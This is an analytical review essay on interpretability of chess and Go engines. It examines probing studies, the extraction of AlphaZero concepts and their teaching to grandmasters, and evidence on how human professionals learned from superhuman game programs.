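In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed an 18-layer network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's evaluations. They probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. Accuracy was as high as 85 percent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. Guessing would achieve about 50 percent. This decline may mean that the late layers use ideas that people don't have. Lomasov and colleagues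 draw roughly this conclusion, describing the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

They also tested whether the concepts could still be detected in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept, and probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on them. For the best type of probe, accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent on knight outposts and from 77 to 73 percent on centre control. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but its detailed results show falls of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points.

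Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network memorises patterns instead of grasping the concepts. They may be partly right, but the test can't distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the probe. The standard positions came from an existing test suite, and a probe that relied on some quirk of that suite would fail on the new positions even if the network handled the concept perfectly. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did even worse on three of the six concepts, but they had very few training examples.

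The decline in the deeper layers has several ordinary explanations. The network may compute a concept early, use it and then discard it. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern for a few concepts in AlphaZero, including threats and material imbalance, and suggested that later layers either discard this information or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

A linear probe can miss a concept that a layer fully encodes if the encoding is nonlinear. Suppose two activations have the same sign when the concept is present, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs when it is absent, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear probe can classify at most three of these four cases correctly, while a probe that multiplies the two activations can classify all four.

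The probes may also do worse in later layers because the information has moved to other tokens. Lomasov and colleagues' network processes a position and a candidate move as a string of 79 tokens, or small units of text. Their two linear probes read only the token from which the network produces its output. By the last layers, that token has to encode an evaluation of the move, so there is less reason for it to encode facts about outposts. Their third probe reads all 79 tokens and also does worse in later layers, but this is weak evidence against the explanation. That probe could match the linear probes by ignoring the other 78 tokens, yet it scored only 62 percent on knight outposts, while one of the linear probes reached 80 percent. The shortfall must come from how the probe was fitted, because it had access to all the information.

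Leela's late layers, at least, contain many features that people can understand. Lin and colleagues found a feature in the last layer that marks the destination of the network's preferred move with 99 percent precision, and others that mark winning and losing positions. Features that affect the choice of move also become concentrated on its starting and ending squares. These layers seem to be turning the network's assessment into a move rather than applying an alien theory of chess. However, Leela was trained differently from the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied.

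These results don't rule out alien concepts. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its internal measure of threats first became more like Stockfish 8's and later less like it. AlphaZero may have found a better measure than the one Stockfish's programmers wrote. Researchers could use a more flexible probe, with an untrained network as a control, to test whether a missing concept has only changed format. If that probe also fails, they could remove the concept from an early layer and see whether the chosen move changes, which would suggest that the network uses the concept before discarding it. Lomasov and colleagues ran neither test, so their results show where linear probes stop detecting six human concepts, but not what replaces those concepts.

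A supervisor should therefore read the middle layers as well as the last, but Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles show that the final layers can override them. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has already defined. When McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Looking there for ideas that people lack requires other methods.

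## How are concepts that people lack extracted from an engine?

Probing needs labelled examples, and people can't label positions for a concept they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by taking the labels from AlphaZero's own search. Their paper is the journal version of the 2023 preprint that describes AlphaZero's queen retreat.

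Schut and colleagues write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. Ideas such as king safety lie in the overlap, M∩H, which is where most work on interpreting networks has focused. Schut and colleagues look instead for M−H, the knowledge that only machines have. Their best-known example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

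A machine may outplay people through sheer computing power, through new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have, or through knowledge people lack. Schut and colleagues set computing power aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge (M−H).

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. To count as knowledge, it must help someone solve a task, and to count as a unit, it must contain nothing irrelevant. In practice, they teach the concept to another player and check whether that player does better on new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this idea to Donald Michie, who in 1988 called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine could teach people what it had learned.

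### From a search tree to a vector

The extraction has four steps:

1. Collect positions. The researchers take two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, go through AlphaZero's games, and keep the positions where the two policy outputs favour different moves. In Schut and colleagues' preprint, 1,308 games gave 3,974 such positions.
2. Search each position with MCTS. This gives the line of play that AlphaZero chooses, and also inferior lines with lower values or fewer visits. The researchers drop pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. The preprint's thresholds were 0.20 in value and 10 percent in visits.
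3. Feed the positions along both lines to the network, and record one layer's activations for each.
4. Find the simplest vector that scores the chosen line higher than the inferior one at every step.

The first step targets ideas that AlphaZero learned late, which are more likely to be complex. A 75-point lead is small, so both versions already play very well.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem:

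minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the inferior line, and T is the length of the lines, which is 5 or 10 in the preprint. As in a linear probe, v · z is a weighted sum of the activations. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero.

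As printed, the formula has a trivial solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring the chosen line to lead by at least 1.

With that margin, an invented layer with three activations shows what the optimisation does:

| | After move 1 | After move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen line | (3, 5, 2) | (4, 2, 1) |
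| Inferior line | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 0) |
| Difference | (2, 4, 0) | (2, −1, 1) |

The answer is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line a lead of exactly 1 after both moves and has a norm of 0.5. The second activation separates the lines better after move 1, but it favours the other line after move 2. Using only the second and third activations would require the vector (0, 0.25, 1.25), which has a norm of 1.5. The optimisation therefore selects the one activation that favours the chosen line throughout. If the first activation tracked how active White's pieces are, the concept would be piece activity.

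Sometimes a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The researchers then reverse the inequality, so that the vector stands for what the chosen line keeps low. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they apply the inequality after every second move.

The problem is much less constrained in a real layer than in the toy example. Layer 19, one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations, and a single pair of lines supplies at most ten inequalities. To narrow the choice, they also compare the chosen line with inferior lines that branch off later. Even then, a ten-move line gives only about 40 inequalities, so some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not any idea lies behind the plan. Finding a vector is therefore almost no evidence of a concept, and the evidence has to come from what the vector does in other positions.

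### Trying the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues first tested the optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled. With labels, they could use a simpler constraint, such as requiring v · z to be at least zero in every position that contains the concept. They report that the method found high-quality vectors from little data.

The preprint also tests amplification, adding a concept vector to the network's activations and checking how its play changes. In the toy example, adding 2v would raise the first activation by 1 and leave the others unchanged. Like activation patching, this can show that a direction affects the choice of move.

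These checks make it plausible that the optimisation can recover a concept when one exists. They are weaker evidence that it works for unknown concepts, where nobody can confirm that the chosen line and the inferior line differ by a single idea. AlphaZero may have chosen a line for two reasons at once, or because its search found a tactical refutation that needs no concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may contain several concepts and that their method looks for one.

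### The teachability filter

Many candidate vectors describe only the position they came from. To remove these, the researchers look for prototypes, positions that exemplify the concept. They search other positions with MCTS and keep those where the same vector scores the chosen line higher at every step. They then split the prototypes at random into training and test sets.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that understands chess but shouldn't know the concept yet. Schut and colleagues check this by measuring overlap, the share of prototypes on which the student and the teacher (the final AlphaZero) rank the same move first. They pick the latest version with an overlap below 0.2.

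Training then adjusts the student to minimise

the sum, over the training prototypes, of KL(teacher's policy, student's policy),

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. Afterwards, the researchers measure the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student hasn't seen.

In the examples Schut and colleagues report, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought students to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. According to the paper, replacing the concept vector with a random one would have produced no improvement. Together, these results suggest that the surviving vectors are not accidents of the optimisation.

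It is less clear that each vector captures a separate idea. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good training material generally, perhaps because they contain harder decisions. A better control would train one student on concept A and another on concept B, then test both students on both concepts. If each student did best on its own concept, that would be good evidence that the two vectors represent different ideas.

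This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The paper attributes that figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it is not the rate at which teaching failed. Presumably, for most candidates, every earlier version that played reasonable chess already agreed with the teacher on at least a fifth of the prototypes. The filter therefore mainly removes ideas that AlphaZero had learned early.

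### The novelty filter

A concept that AlphaZero learned late could still be familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations.

They first compared ranks. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions it covers. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. With 17,184 positions, the ranks were:

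| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The gaps at layer 19 and at layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, are why the researchers searched those two layers.

They then scored each candidate by how well it could be rebuilt from directions found in each set of games:

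novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games).

Each error is the squared length of the part of the vector that the best combination of directions can't reproduce. For example, if a concept vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the directions from human games are the first and second axes, they can't reproduce the 0.8, so the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If the directions from AlphaZero's games are the second and third axes, they reproduce the whole vector, so the error is 0 and the novelty score is 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. Both sets use the same number of directions, k, because a larger set could have a lower error just by having more directions.

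A candidate passed only if its score was positive for every k the researchers tried. This requirement removed 27.1 percent of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### Does a higher rank mean new ideas?

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more independent directions than the human games, so at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's sample are missing from the human sample. Schut and colleagues describe rank, the number of independent directions, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but inferring the number of concepts from rank is much less secure than inferring that directions are missing.

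A direction can be new merely because a combination of familiar features appeared in one sample and not in the other. Suppose the input has two features, such as an open column and a weak king, and the network adds a third activation for positions that have both. Suppose the human games contain only positions with one feature or the other, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while AlphaZero's games also contain positions with both, (1, 1). The input has rank 2 in both samples. Inside the network, the human positions become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2, while AlphaZero's games add (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank to 3. The extra direction counts as new even though any club player would recognise an open column and a weak king together.

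This example also weakens the researchers' main control. They argue that a greater variety of positions shouldn't explain the higher rank later in the network, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than human games at the input. But input rank doesn't measure combinations of input features, which are what chess ideas are mostly about.

Sample size is another problem. The researchers used more positions than any layer has activations, so the sample doesn't cap the rank, but the rank could still rise with more positions. Another 17,000 positions from human games might well add a few hundred directions.

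The network may also represent AlphaZero's games in more detail because it was trained on games like them. An easy test is to use games played by a much weaker version of AlphaZero, which would resemble the training games but contain few superhuman ideas. If the network also represented these games in more detail than human games, its training would be the better explanation. Comparing two samples of human games would show how large a gap arises by chance.

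The novelty score has a similar bias, since the candidate vectors come from AlphaZero's games. A fair test would extract well-known concepts from the same games and score them too. If king safety scored as novel, the score would be measuring where the vector came from instead of whether the concept is new to people.

The rank comparison is weak evidence that the surviving concepts are new, and the novelty filter is only somewhat stronger evidence. These weaknesses don't show that the concepts are familiar, however.

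### Is one sparse, linear vector enough?

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction in the network's activations. They defend this by pointing to the many concepts that linear methods have already recovered, including those that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero. But people had already thought of all those concepts, so recovering them doesn't show how a network stores ideas that people lack. The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched are also late ones, and in a different chess network, Lomasov and colleagues' linear probes for human concepts did worst in late layers. Schut and colleagues accept that their method will miss any concept that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

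Missing some concepts matters little if the goal is only to show that some exist. Sparsity is a bigger concern. A problem of this type always has a best solution with no more non-zero entries than inequalities, so with 40 inequalities the vector needs at most 40 of the 16,384 activations. The concept therefore looks tidy partly because there were so few constraints. The preference for sparsity may also prevent the method from finding concepts that are spread over the whole board, as it may have prevented McGrath and colleagues' probes from finding pawn concepts.

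Outside groups can't repeat the extraction on AlphaZero because DeepMind hasn't released the code or the games. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) is the closest attempt on an open engine, Leela. It also compared chosen and inferior lines, but it learned a whole dictionary of features at once instead of solving for one vector at a time. Training split the dictionary into features that the two lines share and features that distinguish them.

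A linear classifier that used these features to tell chosen lines from inferior ones did only slightly better than guessing. It reached F1 scores of 0.54 to 0.58, where guessing would give about 0.5. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The features meant to tell the lines apart scored 0.57, hardly better than the shared ones at 0.54. Poupart presents two hand-picked features in detail, one linked to protecting pieces and one to threats by a rook, both of which are ideas that beginners learn.

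Poupart's low scores aren't a failed replication, because the classifier had to work on all positions, whereas a concept vector from Schut and colleagues has to work only on its own prototypes. We would expect low scores if the network has no general "good plan" direction and different plans are good for different reasons. But Poupart didn't teach the features to a student or test whether they were new, so the filters that matter most in the AlphaZero study haven't been tried on any other engine.

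Lomasov and colleagues also note a gap in the work of Schut and colleagues, who looked only at standard chess. In Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, a vector should still pick out good plans if it captures an idea, but not if it captures only familiar arrangements of pieces.

Press and Golubev use short programs instead of vectors to represent concepts. They have language models write each program, which answers yes or no for any position, and score it on continuations the models haven't seen. The concepts are readable from the start, but the procedure doesn't favour ideas that people lack, and many of the concepts it found are standard ones, such as being ahead in material.

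### What counts as a new concept?

One concept that passed both filters shows how hard this question is. In its first prototype, White could develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead plays it to g5 and retreats it to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king more exposed, because the pawn is now on h6. In AlphaZero's main line, White soon gives up the queen (worth about nine points) for a bishop and a knight (about six together) and stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

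In the second prototype, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, the move prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's own king on b1, to gain space and open the position.

Every element of this concept is familiar to strong players, who provoke weaknesses, sacrifice material and fight for space. The researchers mapped how the concept relates to human-labelled ones and found connections to space and to recapturing pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common, or why they form a distinct concept. But they argue that describing a new idea in words will always make it sound like old ones, because the words come from ideas people already have.

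That argument is fair, but it also makes the claim of novelty hard to refute. A more cautious reading is that AlphaZero weighs familiar ideas differently than people do. Schut and colleagues lean towards this reading, suggesting that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. By their broad definition, this still counts as superhuman knowledge. The difference would also matter to a supervisor, who could know every idea behind a plan and still reject it.

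The absence of an idea from human games is weak evidence that people don't know it. Players may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky when they are short of time, or because a simpler plan is enough against a fallible opponent. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people play to beat an opponent. The one-in-10,000 estimate for move 37 has the same limit, since it is the chance that a person would play the move, not the chance that a professional could have understood it.

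Human knowledge also changes. AlphaZero often advances the pawn in front of a rook to h6 to hem in the enemy king. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described this habit in a 2019 book on its games, so anyone can now learn it. The habit might still be classed as machine-only knowledge if it is compared with older human games.

A systematic mistake could also pass both filters. If AlphaZero consistently overrated some kind of sacrifice, a student could learn to overrate it as well, and the sacrifice would be rare in human games because people had correctly rejected it. Neither filter checks AlphaZero's judgement against an outside source. Schut and colleagues published the prototypes they showed to grandmasters, so anyone could run a long search on them with current versions of Stockfish and Leela. This check would take little effort and should come before anyone teaches the concepts to people.

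Researchers could test directly whether people already have a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether someone has understood a superhuman chess concept by having them predict where it applies on new boards. The same test would work before any teaching. Researchers would show strong players a few prototypes of the concept, without AlphaZero's moves, and ask which of several new positions belong with them. Players who sort the positions correctly already have some grasp of the concept, whatever its novelty score. If they sort them correctly but still choose a different move, they evaluate the concept differently than AlphaZero does.

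## Can people learn what the engines know?

After filtering AlphaZero's concepts, Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written McGrath and colleagues' paper on AlphaZero, so at least one of the four already knew AlphaZero's style well.

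The experiment had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations that its search had found.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers never named the concepts or labelled the puzzles by concept, and AlphaZero's lines of play were the only teaching material. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Everyone did better in the last phase:

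| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 points, which fits only a score out of 16, so one of its figures is probably wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the total.

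### How much did the grandmasters learn?

The overall gain is 22 percentage points. If every puzzle were an independent trial, its standard error would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 51) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points. The true gain could then plausibly lie anywhere between 4 and 40 points. Even that range is probably too narrow, because puzzles that share a concept and a solver are not independent. The result also leans heavily on one person. Without the grandmaster who started from zero, the gain is 16 points with a standard error of 11, which could easily be chance.

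Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error is too small to fit their other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The least scattered results that fit these counts and the total gain have five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one and two down by one, which gives a standard error of 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the grandmasters improved.

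The study cannot show which concepts the grandmasters learned. Its main example of success is a concept in which AlphaZero plays a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, and only then retreats it to e3. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before teaching and two of four afterwards. In the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. After seeing AlphaZero's lines for another of the puzzles, the grandmaster explained what its quiet queen move prevented, what it protected and which pawn advance it prepared, but called the plan "not natural".

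Those comments suggest real understanding of that plan, but the score adds very little evidence of it. Suppose a grandmaster has a one-in-four chance of solving any puzzle, both before and after teaching. The chance of solving none of four and then at least two of four is about 8 percent, so among 13 concepts we would expect about one such case from luck alone. The lower scores on two concepts are also weak evidence, because with four puzzles in each phase, nobody can tell whether the grandmaster failed to learn the concept or just drew harder puzzles.

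### Concept, hint or calculation?

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the concepts. In the second phase, the grandmasters also learned what kind of answer to expect. Someone who has just seen a dozen puzzles with strange, quiet solutions may start looking for such moves, which would raise their score on any of AlphaZero's puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less open to priming because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas. I doubt that this is enough. The natural move is usually fine in a real game, so knowing that it is probably wrong in a puzzle would be a large hint even to a world champion.

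Neither version of the paper reports a control group, which would show whether players learned specific concepts or only picked up a general hint. Half the players could study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and half for another, and then everyone could attempt puzzles on both. Players who had learned a concept would improve most on the one they studied, whereas a general hint would help equally with both.

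The journal version does answer the objection that the puzzles the grandmasters faced after teaching might have been easier than the ones they faced before. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so differences in difficulty add noise instead of favouring one phase.

The objection that the grading is circular still stands, since AlphaZero's own moves served as the answer key. Outsiders could check those moves with a stronger engine, but they couldn't regrade the grandmasters, because the researchers withheld individual answers for privacy.

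*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt. Its author thinks that strong players often know a concept and notice it on the board, but miss a critical move in the calculation. The bishop puzzle is a good example, because White's later queen sacrifice works only with Black's pawn on h6. A player can know that provoking a pawn move may weaken a king and still not see that it decides whether a sacrifice works several moves later. The preprint by Schut and colleagues notes that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move without choosing it, which fits this account.

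If so, the teaching may have made the grandmasters more willing to trust a type of move they already understood. That would raise their scores, but a supervisor also has to know when such a move fails. Researchers could test this with pairs of positions that look alike, where AlphaZero's idea works in one and loses in the other. Players who had learned the concept would tell the positions apart, while those who had only learned to trust AlphaZero's style would choose the same move in both.

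### Learning from a perfect source

Chess experts tried to learn from machines in this way long before AlphaZero, using exact endgame databases. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while Ken Thompson's database supplied the defender's moves. Browne could have won in 31 moves, but he failed to win within the fifty that the rules allow. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

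This was one player and two attempts, but nobody could dispute the scoring. It also shows that someone can learn to win while still playing far from perfectly, since the second position was again winnable in 31 moves.

In the 1980s, Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko worked with John Roycroft, an authority on composed endgames, on the harder ending of two bishops against a knight. Since 1851, analysts had believed that the defender could draw by reaching a particular fortress. Thompson's database showed that the bishops win anyway, though the win can take up to 66 moves. Such a database gives the right moves in every position but no reasons for them, so an expert who wants to learn the ending has to work out the plan behind the moves. The four grandmasters had to do much the same with AlphaZero's lines.

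### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from Go, where strong programs arrived suddenly and thousands of professional games survive from before and after. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo:

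decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo gives its own choice a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's choice 52 percent, the player scores 97 for decision quality. Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and the first superhuman programs became available to the public. In a model that allows for differences between players and stages of the game, the average move improved by about 0.6 points.

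The researchers also identified the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Players tended to make this move earlier after the programs arrived. Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before 2016 and about 0.09 points worse afterwards. They improved nearly twice as much as familiar moves but remained worse. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's title, which suggests that novelty is what improved players' decisions.

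An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), helps explain what the players learned from. It divides 1.3 million moves, played by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020, into three periods. Until March 2016 there was no superhuman program. For the next 19 months, players could study AlphaGo's published games. From October 2017 they could also run Leela Zero, an open-source program that shows its candidate moves, with a win probability and predicted continuation for each.

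AlphaGo's games alone barely improved human play. The clear improvement came only after Leela Zero's release. The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not merely from its actions. The timing supports this conclusion, but other changes may also explain some of the improvement. Players could now analyze any position, including their own mistakes, and get immediate results, and they had had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. A win probability with a list of expected moves is also reasoning only in a limited sense, because it doesn't show why a move is good.

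South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players who were serving had no access to the programs, and their decisions did not improve, while other players' decisions did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, although soldiers presumably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents.

The grandmasters in the study saw selected lines from AlphaZero's search but couldn't query it. That gave them more to learn from than AlphaGo's games gave Go players, but less than Leela Zero did. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. The Go results are a good reason to expect players to learn more that way.

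### Understanding or memory

Professionals might have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence never seen before, yet decisions at moves 21 to 50 also improved.
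- They looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would run out. These replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if those games had been played before 2016. Human players still appeared more novel afterwards, so they weren't only repeating discoveries from such games.

Together, these tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They do less to rule out memorised local patterns. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, called joseki, and the same corner sequence can occur on thousands of different boards. A game can therefore be new as a whole while most of its moves come from memory. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind says that AlphaGo Zero dropped some human joseki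 in favour of its own, and that these have become the norm in top-level play.

Removing the moves that match KataGo doesn't fully solve this problem. Programs differ in their first choices, and Leela Zero shows several candidates, so a player could have memorised a good move that KataGo ranks second. The strongest existing test is how players reply when an opponent deviates, but players also study how to punish common mistakes. A better test would use positions where stones elsewhere on the board make a familiar corner sequence wrong, because players who understand the sequence should avoid it there.

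In the Korean data, Shin and colleagues found that players improved mostly in their first 50 moves, or about the first hundred of the game. From there until each player's 140th move, decisions were no better than before AlphaGo. Choi, Kang and colleagues analysed 749,190 professional moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023) and also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. This is what we would expect if players had learned patterns and general principles that apply when the board is fairly empty, but had not become better at calculating complicated fights.

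Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied those fights in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to predict who would end up with each part of the board, added single stones at random points, and recorded which groups and contested areas had predictions that changed together. From these links they computed a number they call tension, which is high when many fights depend on each other, so that one move can affect several.

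Tension in professional games has risen to only slightly below the level in Leela Zero's games. But high tension alone isn't a sign of skill, since random moves and beginners both produce more of it than professionals do. The rise also began around 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals, although it was steepest from 2016 to 2019. If Shin and colleagues are right that decision quality was flat until 2016, professional games started becoming more complicated years before the quality of play began to improve.

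In balanced positions, human error rates still rise as the fights accumulate, while engine error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than engines do. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports the stronger claim in their title.

All these studies use a Go program to judge the players. If professionals adopted moves that KataGo or Leela Zero overrates, the change would probably count as progress by these measures. Ratings can't correct for this, because everyone's opponents improved at the same time. A more independent check would compare how today's professionals and those of ten years ago perform against the same program with the same handicap. It's too late to test the earlier players as they were then, but matches from before 2016 against programs that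 still run could serve as a rough baseline.

### Chess players and their computers

Chess had no single shock like AlphaGo, and the evidence there is less dramatic. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65. The best players' decisions improved gradually. Juniors made a clear jump around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the best players.

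The top players' accuracy correlates strongly with the strength of the best available engine (0.75), but this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement. Both rose over the same decades, as did access to game databases and strong opponents online, among other things.

Around 2018, Magnus Carlsen began to sacrifice material more readily for long-term advantages, and in 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero. He went 125 games without defeat from July 2018 to October 2020, but the quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below his peak in 2012 and 2013. A player can evidently absorb an engine's style and win with it without agreeing with engines more often.

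Bilalić and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference from Go. Chess engines had overtaken people by the mid-2000s, so players could already learn from programs far stronger than themselves, and the neural-network engines added little. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was much weaker than the top professionals, and within a few years the programs were much stronger. The chess study also leaves out each player's first ten moves, where the largest gains in Go would appear.

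An older comparison suggests that people learn from a machine only if it plays better than they do. In the 1980s, West German players could buy chess computers, but Soviet players mostly couldn't. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Gaessler and Piezunka found that the West Germans improved more than the Soviets over the period, but that the computers helped only players weaker than the machines.

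A stronger teacher isn't enough. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed players on Lichess, where anyone can have an engine review a finished game. The number of games players had reviewed wasn't clearly related to how well they later played against other people, but the number of losses they had reviewed was, at least in the study's fuller model. This doesn't prove that the reviews helped, because players who choose to study their losses may be more serious about improving. Another possible obstacle is that an engine's score assumes near-perfect play from both sides. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that such evaluations often have limited practical value for people and recommends adapting them to the player's level.

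### Does a better player make a better judge?

All of this research tests whether people learn to play better, which usually means more like an engine. Overseeing an engine instead requires people to accept its good moves and reject its bad ones. Training can improve one of these abilities while harming the other.

Suppose an engine picks the wrong move in 10 of 200 positions. A player who has never studied with it is wrong in 40 of the 200, and her errors are unrelated to the engine's. After training she is wrong in only 20, but she has picked up half of the engine's own mistakes. If she objects whenever she prefers a different move, the results are:

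| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's bad moves she objects to (of 10) | 8 | 5 |
| Engine's good moves she objects to (of 190) | 38 | 15 |

She has become a much better player, and 25 percent of her objections are now right, up from 17 percent. But she also misses half of the engine's mistakes, up from a fifth. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. For a supervisor whose main job is to catch rare, serious failures, it would be a change for the worse.

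Nobody knows how closely real players fit this example. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professional Go moves match those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions. Agreement would also rise if players were learning from the program which moves are really good, so the trend can't show how many errors players copied along with the good moves.

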